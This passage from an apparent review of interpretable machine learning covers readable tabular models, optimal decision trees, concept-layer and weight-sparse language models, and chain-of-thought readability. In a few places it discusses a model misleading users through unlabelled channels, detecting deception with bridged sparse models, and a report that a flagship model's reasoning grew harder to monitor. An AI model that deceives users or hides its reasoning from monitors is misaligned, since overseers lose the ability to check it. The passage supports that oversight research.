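A test set from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since asthma patients there really did survive more often. Finding it required someone who could read the model and knew that asthma is dangerous. A similarly misleading curve for an obscure blood marker might have gone unnoticed.

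Removing a term also may not remove its effect, because other features can carry some of the same information. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to train models to identify those who had had a heart attack. At a threshold meant to catch 85% of cases, their EBM detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. Averaged over repeated runs, the gap was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every curve and surface that involved sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and also adjusting the constant for each sex reduced it to 1.0.

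Using a separate threshold for each sex worked about as well, leaving a gap of 1.3 points for the EBM and 1.1 for XGBoost, an opaque model made of many trees. The researchers could see from the readable model where some of the disparity came from, but they did not need that model to reduce the gap.

### Searching for the best small tree

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and each path ends in a leaf that contains a prediction. The classic method for building one, CART, dates from 1984. It picks the question that helps most at that step, then repeats this within each branch without revising earlier choices. This can miss good trees. For example, if the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, a tree that uses both inputs is always right, but neither input helps by itself, so CART has no basis for choosing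 either one first.

Newer methods search for the tree that minimises an overall objective,

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. There are far too many trees to check one by one, so the search discards whole groups of them. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has seven leaves and an error rate of 28%, for a total of 0.35. No tree with 35 or more leaves can beat it, because the leaves alone would cost that much. If a partly built tree has five finished leaves that already misclassify 30% of all applicants, every way of completing it will also cost at least 0.35, and the search can skip them all. Some errors are unavoidable for any tree. If 100 applicants have identical records and 30 of them default, at least 30 predictions will be wrong.

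GOSDT, short for Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, works this way. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applied it to credit records that the scoring company FICO had released for a competition on explaining black boxes. It found a tree with seven leaves in 8.1 seconds, and the tree predicted defaults with about 72% accuracy. Boosted trees reached 72.3% and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%. To save time, GOSDT can restrict its search to questions that a boosted model already uses.

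The main benefit of optimal trees seems to be that they are smaller. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared GOSDT with ordinary trees at most six questions deep. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train.

### Rudin's case and the older view

Results like the credit tree support an argument Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the rest, and a person refused a loan cannot tell whether it is wrong in hers. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. Rudin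 and colleagues give the example of a lender that names two factors in a refusal but does not say how it combined them or whether other factors mattered.

If readable models were much less accurate, a hospital or a court might still accept these problems. Rudin's case therefore depends heavily on her claim that readable models lose little or no accuracy on most tasks of this kind. She adds that reading a model can help people improve it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and refine the problem.

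The statistician Leo Breiman took the opposing view in 2001, writing that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Rudin replies that Breiman was thinking of linear models and CART trees, which are weaker than today's additive models and optimised trees. At the time, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO, told Breiman that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception. Some researchers still expect a trade-off, and *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) says that readable models may lose accuracy because their structure is restricted.

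### Why a large set of good models may contain a simple one

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from another of Breiman's observations. Many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally accurate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss is within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

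$$R_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $f^*$ is the best model in the class.

The argument that a large Rashomon set contains simple models assumes that every complex model lies within some distance $\delta$ of a simpler one. Suppose a risk score has a single adjustable weight, and the simple versions are those with a whole-number weight, which a nurse can add up by hand. Every weight is then within 0.5 of a simple one. If all weights from 3.1 to 6.4 fit the data equally well, that range has room for three separate intervals of width 1, so it must contain at least three whole numbers, in this case 4, 5 and 6. If only weights from 3.2 to 3.6 fit the data, the range is too narrow to guarantee a whole number, and it contains none.

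The general proof does the same with balls of radius $\delta$ in a space of functions. Each ball that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simpler model, and balls that do not overlap contain different ones. The more non-overlapping balls fit, the more models there are that are both simple and accurate.

Rudin and colleagues describe how noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes, can make the set large:

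1. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from one sample to another.
2. Performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new data, so it is easier to overfit.
3. The analyst notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best one.

Noise leaves the underlying process as complex as it was but makes the complicated parts hard to learn from the available data, so a complex model has little advantage over a simple one. With much more data, some of those parts could become learnable, and complex models could regain their advantage.

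The closeness assumption is also easier to accept in general than to check for a particular model. Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable because small trees can approximate deeper ones and a boosted model is equivalent to one deep tree. But that deep tree may have thousands of leaves, and the theorem does not guarantee that a seven-leaf tree lies close enough to it. A model from a simpler class can also be unreadable, as with a polynomial of degree nine, which is simpler than one of degree ten but which few people could read any more than the other.

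Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. Whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime is partly random given what the records contain, so aleatoric uncertainty is high and even the best model makes many mistakes. A photograph of a chair, in contrast, always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. A hospital could have both kinds of problem. An X-ray nearly determines whether a patient has a bone spur, but her records leave a lot of doubt about whether she will need a new knee in five years.

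The noise argument applies to real outcomes, not to the outputs of a trained model. If a complicated function determines the labels without randomness, the Rashomon set can be tiny. A trained black box is such a function, so a simple imitation of it usually loses some accuracy, even when an equally simple model trained on the real outcomes does not. A poor imitation therefore doesn't show that the problem is too complex for a readable model, though developers sometimes conclude that it does.

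For some classes of model, software can now list the whole Rashomon set. For US data on reoffending, the program TreeFARMS found 1,365 good small decision trees. A user can search the list for a tree that meets a further requirement, for example that a longer criminal record never lowers the predicted risk.

The existence of many good models also limits what anyone can learn by reading one of them. On the credit data, scrambling an external risk rating raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but raised the loss of a layered additive model by only 1%, though the two were about equally accurate. The additive model relied more on the number of recent credit inquiries. Someone can read or measure either model accurately and still learn little about what makes people default.

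### Measured differences in accuracy

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four kinds of opaque model on 13 real datasets, with an average AUC of 0.917. An additive model with smooth curves but no pairwise terms reached 0.900, and a linear model reached 0.883. The curves therefore accounted for half the difference between the linear model and the opaque ones. They attribute the rest to interactions, which the additive model cannot represent without pairwise terms.

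They also measured how much of an opaque model its post hoc explanations capture. For SHAP, they averaged the attributions of records with similar values of a feature to get one curve per feature, then added the curves without any further fitting. The resulting predictor had an AUC of 0.895 and reproduced about 80% of the variation in the opaque model's predictions. The LIME version had an AUC of only 0.845, lower than the linear model's, partly because LIME's weights are systematically too small. A designer who wants one curve per feature could therefore fit the curves directly to the data with about the same accuracy, and the curves would then be the model itself rather than a partial account of another one.

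Explainable boosting machines can include pairs of features, and their AUC is closer to that of opaque models. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), they came within 0.0014 AUC of LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, on 24 real datasets. The table lists these comparisons, along with those for the credit data and the heart survey, where the opaque model is TabICL, a tabular foundation model.

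| Source | Data | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selbæk and Hammer | 13 real datasets | 0.900 (curves only) | 0.917 (average of four) |
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* | 24 real datasets | 0.908 (EBM) | 0.909 (LightGBM) |
| Rudin and colleagues | Credit records | 0.806 (layered additive model) | 0.799 (support vector machine) |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Heart survey | 0.843 (EBM) | 0.844 (TabICL) |

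Models classed as readable are not equally easy to read. The 2026 comparison with LightGBM also tested two designs more compact than the EBM. Over all its datasets, real and artificial, their AUC was 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the EBM and the boosted trees. Much of the performance lost by using a readable model seems to come from keeping the model small.

Averages also hide datasets on which readable models are much less accurate. In the tests in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, XGBoost beat an additive model without pairs on 5 of 10 classification datasets but on 12 of 14 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity. One likely reason is that a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of a boundary, so a slightly wrong score often doesn't change the predicted class.

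Bicycle rentals show how large the difference can be. At 8 a.m., rentals are far above average on working days because of commuters, but below average on days off. A single curve for the hour falls between the two and is wrong for both. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) found that an EBM's root mean square error on these data was 99.8 rentals without pairwise interactions and 49.4 with them.

Billa and colleagues provide the broadest comparison for a designer who has already decided on a readable model. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets, with four methods appearing in both groups. EBMs ranked first in regression, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. A direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression. In classification,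 EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly, but the order of the rest changed from one dataset to the next. Billa and colleagues could not predict the best classifier from a dataset's size, balance or other characteristics. They included no opaque models, so their results cannot show how much accuracy, if any, a designer loses by choosing a readable one.

### Comparison with tabular foundation models

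Tabular foundation models are a newer competitor. Developers pretrain a large network on many tables. A user then gives it labelled rows from a new table, and it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. In the heart survey, Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two of these models from 2025. TabICL had an AUC of 0.8440 using all 265,240 training rows, and TabPFN v2 had 0.8395 using samples of 10,000 rows. The EBM's AUC of 0.8430 was within 0.005 of both, a difference the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

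This is one survey, and it is not a demanding test of complex models. Plain logistic regression reached 0.8405, so a more flexible method had little to gain. The noise argument predicts this for such data, but we can infer little from the result about tables with strong interactions, and newer foundation models may do better.

The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier work on this survey had often reported AUCs near 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reproduced that figure with all ten of their models, then removed an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest scan, two inputs that tend to follow from heart disease instead of preceding it. Every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models. Using such inputs is the "target leakage" in the paper's title, which is a different problem from leakage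 through concepts.

### Whether readable models help people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested some of the expected benefits in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and it was either transparent, with its weights shown, or a black box that showed only the inputs and the prediction. The models were otherwise equivalent.

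People who saw the transparent two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. The model was badly wrong about some unusual apartments, and people who saw its weights were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than people who saw only a black box. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartments' odd features.

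This is consistent with the asthma example because the tasks were different. The medical researchers knew the subject and were examining a whole model before anyone used it. The participants in the experiments were judging one prediction at a time, and the clue to each mistake was in the apartment's description, not in the weights. Readability may be more useful for auditing a model than for supervising its individual decisions. However, the evidence for auditing is a handful of well-known cases, while the evidence against easy gains in supervision comes from large controlled experiments.

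Readers also struggle with models more complicated than a two-feature sum. In a user study of 25 people, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* compared two displays of how the hour affects bicycle rentals. One showed the usual curve with heat maps for pairs of features, and the other replaced the heat maps with separate curves for conditions such as working days and days off. People answered 34% of the questions correctly with the heat maps and 54% with the separate curves. Even the 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning got only 31% right with the heat maps. The study was small and showed the two displays in the same order every time, so practice may account for some of the difference. The low score with heat maps is still a concern because the most accurate additive models usually rely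 on feature pairs.

Koike argues that even the individual curves and surfaces are often too irregular to read. Methods such as EBMs are designed to fit the data as closely as possible, which can produce sharp local jumps that nobody can compare with what is known about the subject. In an EBM trained on data about *Titanic* passengers, the curves for age and ticket price were so uneven that the underlying trends were hard to see. A doctor checking a similar curve for blood pressure would have to decide whether each small dip was a fault like the one with asthma, a real effect or noise.

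Koike's alternative builds the whole prediction from a few smooth hills and valleys, each defined on two features. With three of them, the *Titanic* model gives women in first class a higher chance of survival and older passengers in third class a lower one, which agrees with the historical record. On the bicycle data, a model with 15 hills and valleys had an error of 66.0 rentals, compared with 99.8 for the EBM without feature pairs and 49.4 with them. Koike judged the models' readability by comparing plots and did not test it with readers.

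## Language models trained to be interpretable

Unlike patient records, text has no columns with ready-made meanings. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers before it predicts a missing token. A designer who wants readable parts has to create them during training. Steerling-8B is trained to use a predefined list of named concepts. Weight-sparse transformers start without named concepts. Training removes nearly all of their connections, and researchers then work out what the remaining ones do.

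### A library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters, built by Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, which described it in August 2026. Like the bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues, it needs training data with concept labels. Its training data run to more than a trillion tokens, too much to label by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic labeling system called Atlas.

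1. A language model read 44 million short passages and tagged each with free-form phrases, such as "pokemon" or "lure use". This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. A language model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 clusters with low ratings.
3. The language model named and described the remaining clusters, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left about 33,600 topics. Guide Labs added a little over a hundred labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters related to AI alignment.
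4. A smaller network learned to assign the labels and applied them to 1.5 trillion tokens.

A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, typically of 150 to 256 tokens, but not where. The automatic labels are also noisier than the library. A language model rated each concept's relevance to its passage on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant barely present. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, and those the smaller network assigned to new passages averaged 2.94.

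A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs also tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts, each made up of words that were unusually common in passages with that concept's label. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent one in 17%. In a blind follow-up on 34 concepts, raters gave Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

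These results are encouraging, but they cover only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library. The study also tested names against labelled text, so it cannot show that the trained model's unit for "sports injury" responds to sports injuries.

### Splitting a prediction into contributions

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills the blank it is most confident about, and repeats until none are left. For each blank, the network's last layer produces a vector $h$. An ordinary model would multiply $h$ by one row of an output matrix, $W_y$, to get a score called a logit for each possible token $y$. Steerling first rewrites $h$ as a sum:

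$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, from 0 to 1, and $K_i$ is a vector learned for that concept. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which training forms without labels. The residual channel $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones enter the sum. Because the output step is linear, each logit splits in the same way:

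$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

Suppose the model is completing "The X-ray shows a bone …" and its vectors have only two numbers. The output row for "spur" is $(1, 0.5)$ and the row for "fracture" is $(0.5, 1)$. The concept "osteoarthritis" has the vector $(2, 0)$ and a strength of 0.9, so it adds $0.9 \times (2 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.5) = 1.80$ to the logit for "spur". The other entries are calculated the same way.

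| Part of $h$ | "spur" | "fracture" |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis: 0.9 × (2, 0) | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Sports injury: 0.5 × (0, 2) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unnamed concept: 0.5 × (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Residual: (−0.24, 0.48) | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Logit | 2.70 | 2.76 |

The model scores "fracture" higher than "spur". If a user sets "sports injury" to 0 and leaves the other rows unchanged, "fracture" falls to 1.76 and "spur" to 2.20, so "spur" then scores higher. Anyone can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

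The split is exact because the residual $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h$ minus the concept terms, so the sum would equal $h$ even if the concept vectors were random. An edit therefore works only if the residual stays fixed. If the software recalculated $\varepsilon$ after the user removed "sports injury", the new residual would include the removed term and the logits would not change.

### What can travel outside the names

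The split therefore explains less of a prediction when more of that prediction comes from the residual. Guide Labs trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss, and randomly drops residual values during training so that the model relies on them less. It then measures the size of the concept contributions as a share of the total. The average share was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions.

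In the example, the share for "fracture" is $2.40/2.76$, or 87%. Yet the residual changes the answer, because "spur" would lead by 2.70 to 2.40 without it. A high average share therefore does not show that the residual is unimportant for a given output. The share also includes unnamed concepts, and the two named concepts account for only 69% of the "fracture" logit.

Removing the residual would automatically raise the share to 100%. Guide Labs kept it in Steerling because a smaller model it tested lost too much capability without one. The residual evidently carries something useful that nobody has named.

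This is a serious problem for safety because only about eight of the library's labels concern alignment, while science accounts for 38% of its concepts. If a model learned to mislead users in a way that no label describes, the behaviour would have to pass through unnamed concepts, the residual, or leakage in a named concept's score.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs starts training with the recorded labels and gradually replaces them with the model's own concept scores. It also penalises linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts. Its tests of the named concepts still do not rule out leakage. In one test, a language model rated how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most fit the concept's name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. This checks the concept's effect on the output but not what activates it.

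The other test measures how well the model detects concepts in new text. The published error of 0.002 is weak evidence that the concept scores are accurate, because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. Suppose a passage has eight labels, about the average when Guide Labs tested its labelling network. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have an error of about 0.0022, which matches the published figure when rounded to three decimals.

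### Steering with a concept

Steering means pushing the model's output towards or away from a concept without changing the prompt. To promote a concept the user has picked, the software adds the concept's vector to the network's activity at every blank, from a chosen layer onwards. To suppress it, the software subtracts the vector and lowers the logits of tokens that the concept promotes. It leaves the logits of other tokens alone, because simply subtracting the concept's contribution would raise every token that the concept opposes. In one test, simple subtraction of "academic and commercial publishing" promoted the unrelated word "breakpoints".

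The effect of this operation is harder to predict than that of the edit in the table. The later layers process the added vector, so the only way to learn its effect is to run the model. Guide Labs had a language model rate texts generated for 72 random concepts on how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
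| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after additional training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced clearly worse text. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active at any steering strength. The concept vectors were on the computation path, but the model had not been trained with injected vectors. Guide Labs then added short training phases that rewarded the model for responding to injected concepts. Evidently, a readable component on the computation path needs training before it works as a control.

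### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained many small models over three orders of magnitude of compute to test whether making models readable hurts performance more as they grow. The models included both left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each compute budget, the researchers estimated the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve in which that loss is proportional to $C^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is the compute. A more negative $\alpha$ means that loss falls faster as compute increases.

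The exponent was −0.060 for ordinary left-to-right models and −0.070 with the concept layer. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it. Guide Labs describes the concept layer's effect on performance as a small, fixed offset, not a growing penalty. But the offset is in the exponents, so the difference in loss isn't constant. Taken literally, the curves imply that models with the concept layer catch up as compute increases.

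That is probably too optimistic. As Guide Labs itself notes, the library is the same size at every scale, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million but only 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, which makes the larger ones appear to improve faster than they otherwise would. The sweeps support the more modest claim that the performance penalty shows no sign of growing. A curve fitted to the small concept models, which assumed a minimum loss that no amount of compute could remove, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, compared with an actual loss of 2.72.

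The interpretability measures also improved with compute in the small models, although Steerling's concept share of 0.876 was below the 0.915 predicted from the compute trend. Later training can reverse some of these gains. When Guide Labs trained Steerling to follow instructions, the measured overlap between the model's named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

Guide Labs compared the full-size model with open models that used 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives average percentage scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

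| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base score is about 11% below the average of the other models, which matches the company's claim of roughly 10%. After instruction training, it is 26% below. The other models are also not the best of their size as of late 2026.

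The concept layer may not be responsible for all of the gap. Guide Labs found that it had trained the model on too little mathematics and code, and that hiding too many tokens late in training had damaged the model's general knowledge. Training on another 150 billion tokens repaired much of this. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the concept layer would require training an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model on the same data in the same way.

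All these figures come from the developer, Guide Labs. It has released the models, so other researchers can repeat the tests, but no independent evaluation appears to have been published by early October 2026.

### Removing nearly all the connections

A concept library limits researchers to ideas that someone thought to label. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to make the network itself simple enough to understand. They trained small transformers, the standard type of language model, on Python code.

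In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to every channel that carries information between layers. Training can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. To make this difficult, the OpenAI researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and set the rest to zero. They began training with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

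They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close a string of text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. The method gives each part of the network an on–off switch and trains the switches to keep the loss low with as few parts as possible. A part that is switched off is held at its average value over the training data rather than set to zero. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

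The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, because it could do the task with everything else switched off, and necessary, because removing it from the intact model severely damaged performance. More than one circuit may still fit, as Méloux and colleagues found even in tiny networks, but having fewer connections presumably leaves less room for alternatives.

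The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to close, an attention head, which copies information between positions, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

A circuit for closing lists is a better test of understanding because the researchers could use it to predict the model's mistakes. The model must decide whether a list is nested inside another and so needs two closing brackets. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting.

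Suppose the model treats a list as nested when opening brackets average more than 0.15 per token. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.10, and a nested list with two averages 0.20, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat one. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model mistake that list for a nested one. The OpenAI researchers found both errors in the sparse model, and long lists also confused ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting the sparse model's errors on new inputs is stronger evidence for this explanation than a plausible diagram.

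These examples are favourable because the researchers chose circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day on each of the three and could only partly interpret the one that tracks a variable's type. Most parts of the circuits also have other functions. The parts in the simplified account of the bracket circuit have four connections within the circuit and 283 to the rest of the network.

### The price of sparse weights

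If the total number of weights is fixed, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, because training has more ways to arrange the connections. However, Gao and colleagues have so far had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable ordinary one, both to train and to run, and they do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

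They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model that had already been trained. Before each main step of the calculation, small functions called bridges translated the activity of one model into that of the other. Training rewarded accurate translation and also required hybrids, which ran partly through each model, to give nearly the same output as the ordinary model.

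The researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that represents the type of mark, then used the bridge to translate that change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the ordinary model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

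Under the causal test, a circuit is an intrinsic explanation of the sparse model because it is part of that model's computation. The same circuit is a post hoc explanation of the ordinary model, though researchers can test it by intervening. Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged model only for an important behaviour, such as deception, and using it in a safety case. That would take fewer resources, but the developer would have to know which behaviour to look for.

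### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains how a model does one chosen task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else in other contexts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover all the contexts in which a single weight matters.

Their software sets one weight to zero, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and prompts a language model to describe what those places have in common. The language model writes its description as a small program, such as one that looks for a letter after a quotation mark. To score the program, the software restores the weight only where the program predicts that the weight matters, then only in the remaining places.

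Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. With the weight restored only at the positions the program predicts, the loss is still 0.002 too high, so those positions account for 80% of the effect. With the weight restored only at the other positions, the loss is 0.009 too high, so they account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and $100\% - 10\% = 90\%$. Programs need a score of at least 75%, and they may not apply to more than half of all positions, because a program that predicted every position would otherwise score well.

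| Model | Explained, same text | Explained, ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of the story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. On the text that the language model had seen, even ordinary models seem to have a fair number of explainable weights, but almost none of those explanations hold up in the strict test on ten new texts. Sparse models keep their advantage in this test, though 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no reliable short description. A larger share of the most important weights, about a quarter, is explained in the sparse models. Even a successful description identifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

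### Other ways to build in readable parts

Gao and colleagues at Peking University and elsewhere, whose survey supplied the causal test, sort intrinsic designs for language models into five families based on what they rely on: readable functions, named concepts, separable representations, separate modules, or sparsity. Several designs combine more than one of these.

CB-LLM, a concept-bottleneck language model from 2025, has named concepts and an unnamed path beside them, as Steerling does. During training, an adversarial network learns to detect concept information in the unnamed path, and the model learns to remove that information. This makes it harder for the unnamed path to duplicate the concepts, but the path can still carry any information that the named concepts don't cover.

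Codebook features are learned without labels. During training, the model learns a fixed list of entries and has to replace each internal vector with a combination of a few of them. Researchers can then look at where each entry occurs and try to name it. The published tests used fairly small models and a limited set of tasks.

Backpack language models give each word in the vocabulary several fixed, readable vectors for its different senses, so "spur" might have one for bones and one for horse riding. A network weights each sense according to the context, and the model predicts from the weighted sum. Changing a sense vector has a simple effect on every prediction that uses it, but the weighting network is still opaque.

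Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The survey counts this as intrinsic because researchers can see which experts handled a token, and sending it to different experts would change the output. But knowing the route may explain very little. If all medical text goes to expert 12, an engineer still has to find out what expert 12 does, and it may be as opaque as any other network. The OpenAI team suggests that the two approaches could be combined by giving experts sparse weights, which could make sparse models more efficient.

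Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace single weights with curves that people can plot, somewhat like an additive model with many layers. The survey cites work showing that they are slow, unstable to train and often worse than standard networks at larger sizes. They currently seem like poor candidates for large language models.

### Whether written reasoning counts

No frontier developer is known to have built its main model with a layer of named concepts or with sparse weights. In the most capable models, the closest thing to a readable path from input to answer is the reasoning they write before answering.

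This text appears to pass the causal test. A left-to-right model computes each token from all the earlier ones, so its answer can depend on the reasoning before it. Suppose a model writes, "The joint space is narrow, which suggests osteoarthritis." A researcher can change "narrow" to "normal" and let the model continue. If the diagnosis changes, the sentence influenced the original answer.

If the diagnosis stays the same, the model may have got its answer from the original question, which it can still read. That route bypasses the reasoning just as a residual channel bypasses named concepts, and no layer splits the answer into a part from the question and a part from the reasoning. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs treat written reasoning as a post hoc explanation that can fail, because ordinary training does not tie the text to the hidden calculation.

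How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies by task, so calling all such reasoning post hoc seems too strong. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do for each token. In a long multiplication, it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, so changing a digit in them should make the answer wrong. For an easy question, the model may have computed the answer before it writes anything. Researchers therefore have to measure this dependence for each kind of task.

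People must also be able to understand the reasoning text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. That could happen even if the answers still depended on the reasoning, for example if the text became terse or used words in unusual ways. Steerling's architecture fixes which concepts exist and how they enter each logit, though their names may be wrong. An ordinary reasoning model has no such structure, so developers have to check with each new model whether people can still follow what it writes.

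## Epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between models

The knee model can output 0.5 for both a borderline joint and an unfamiliar metal implant. One way to tell these cases apart is to train several models that fit the training data about equally well, as the members of a Rashomon set do, and compare their predictions. Models that have all learned from thousands of borderline joints should give similar probabilities for another. Their predictions for an implant may differ widely, because nothing in the training data determines what they output for it.

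Bayesian statistics makes this idea precise. It starts with a prior, a distribution over parameter settings before training. The training data $D$ turn the prior into a posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$, which favours the settings that fit the data. The prediction then averages over all settings:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

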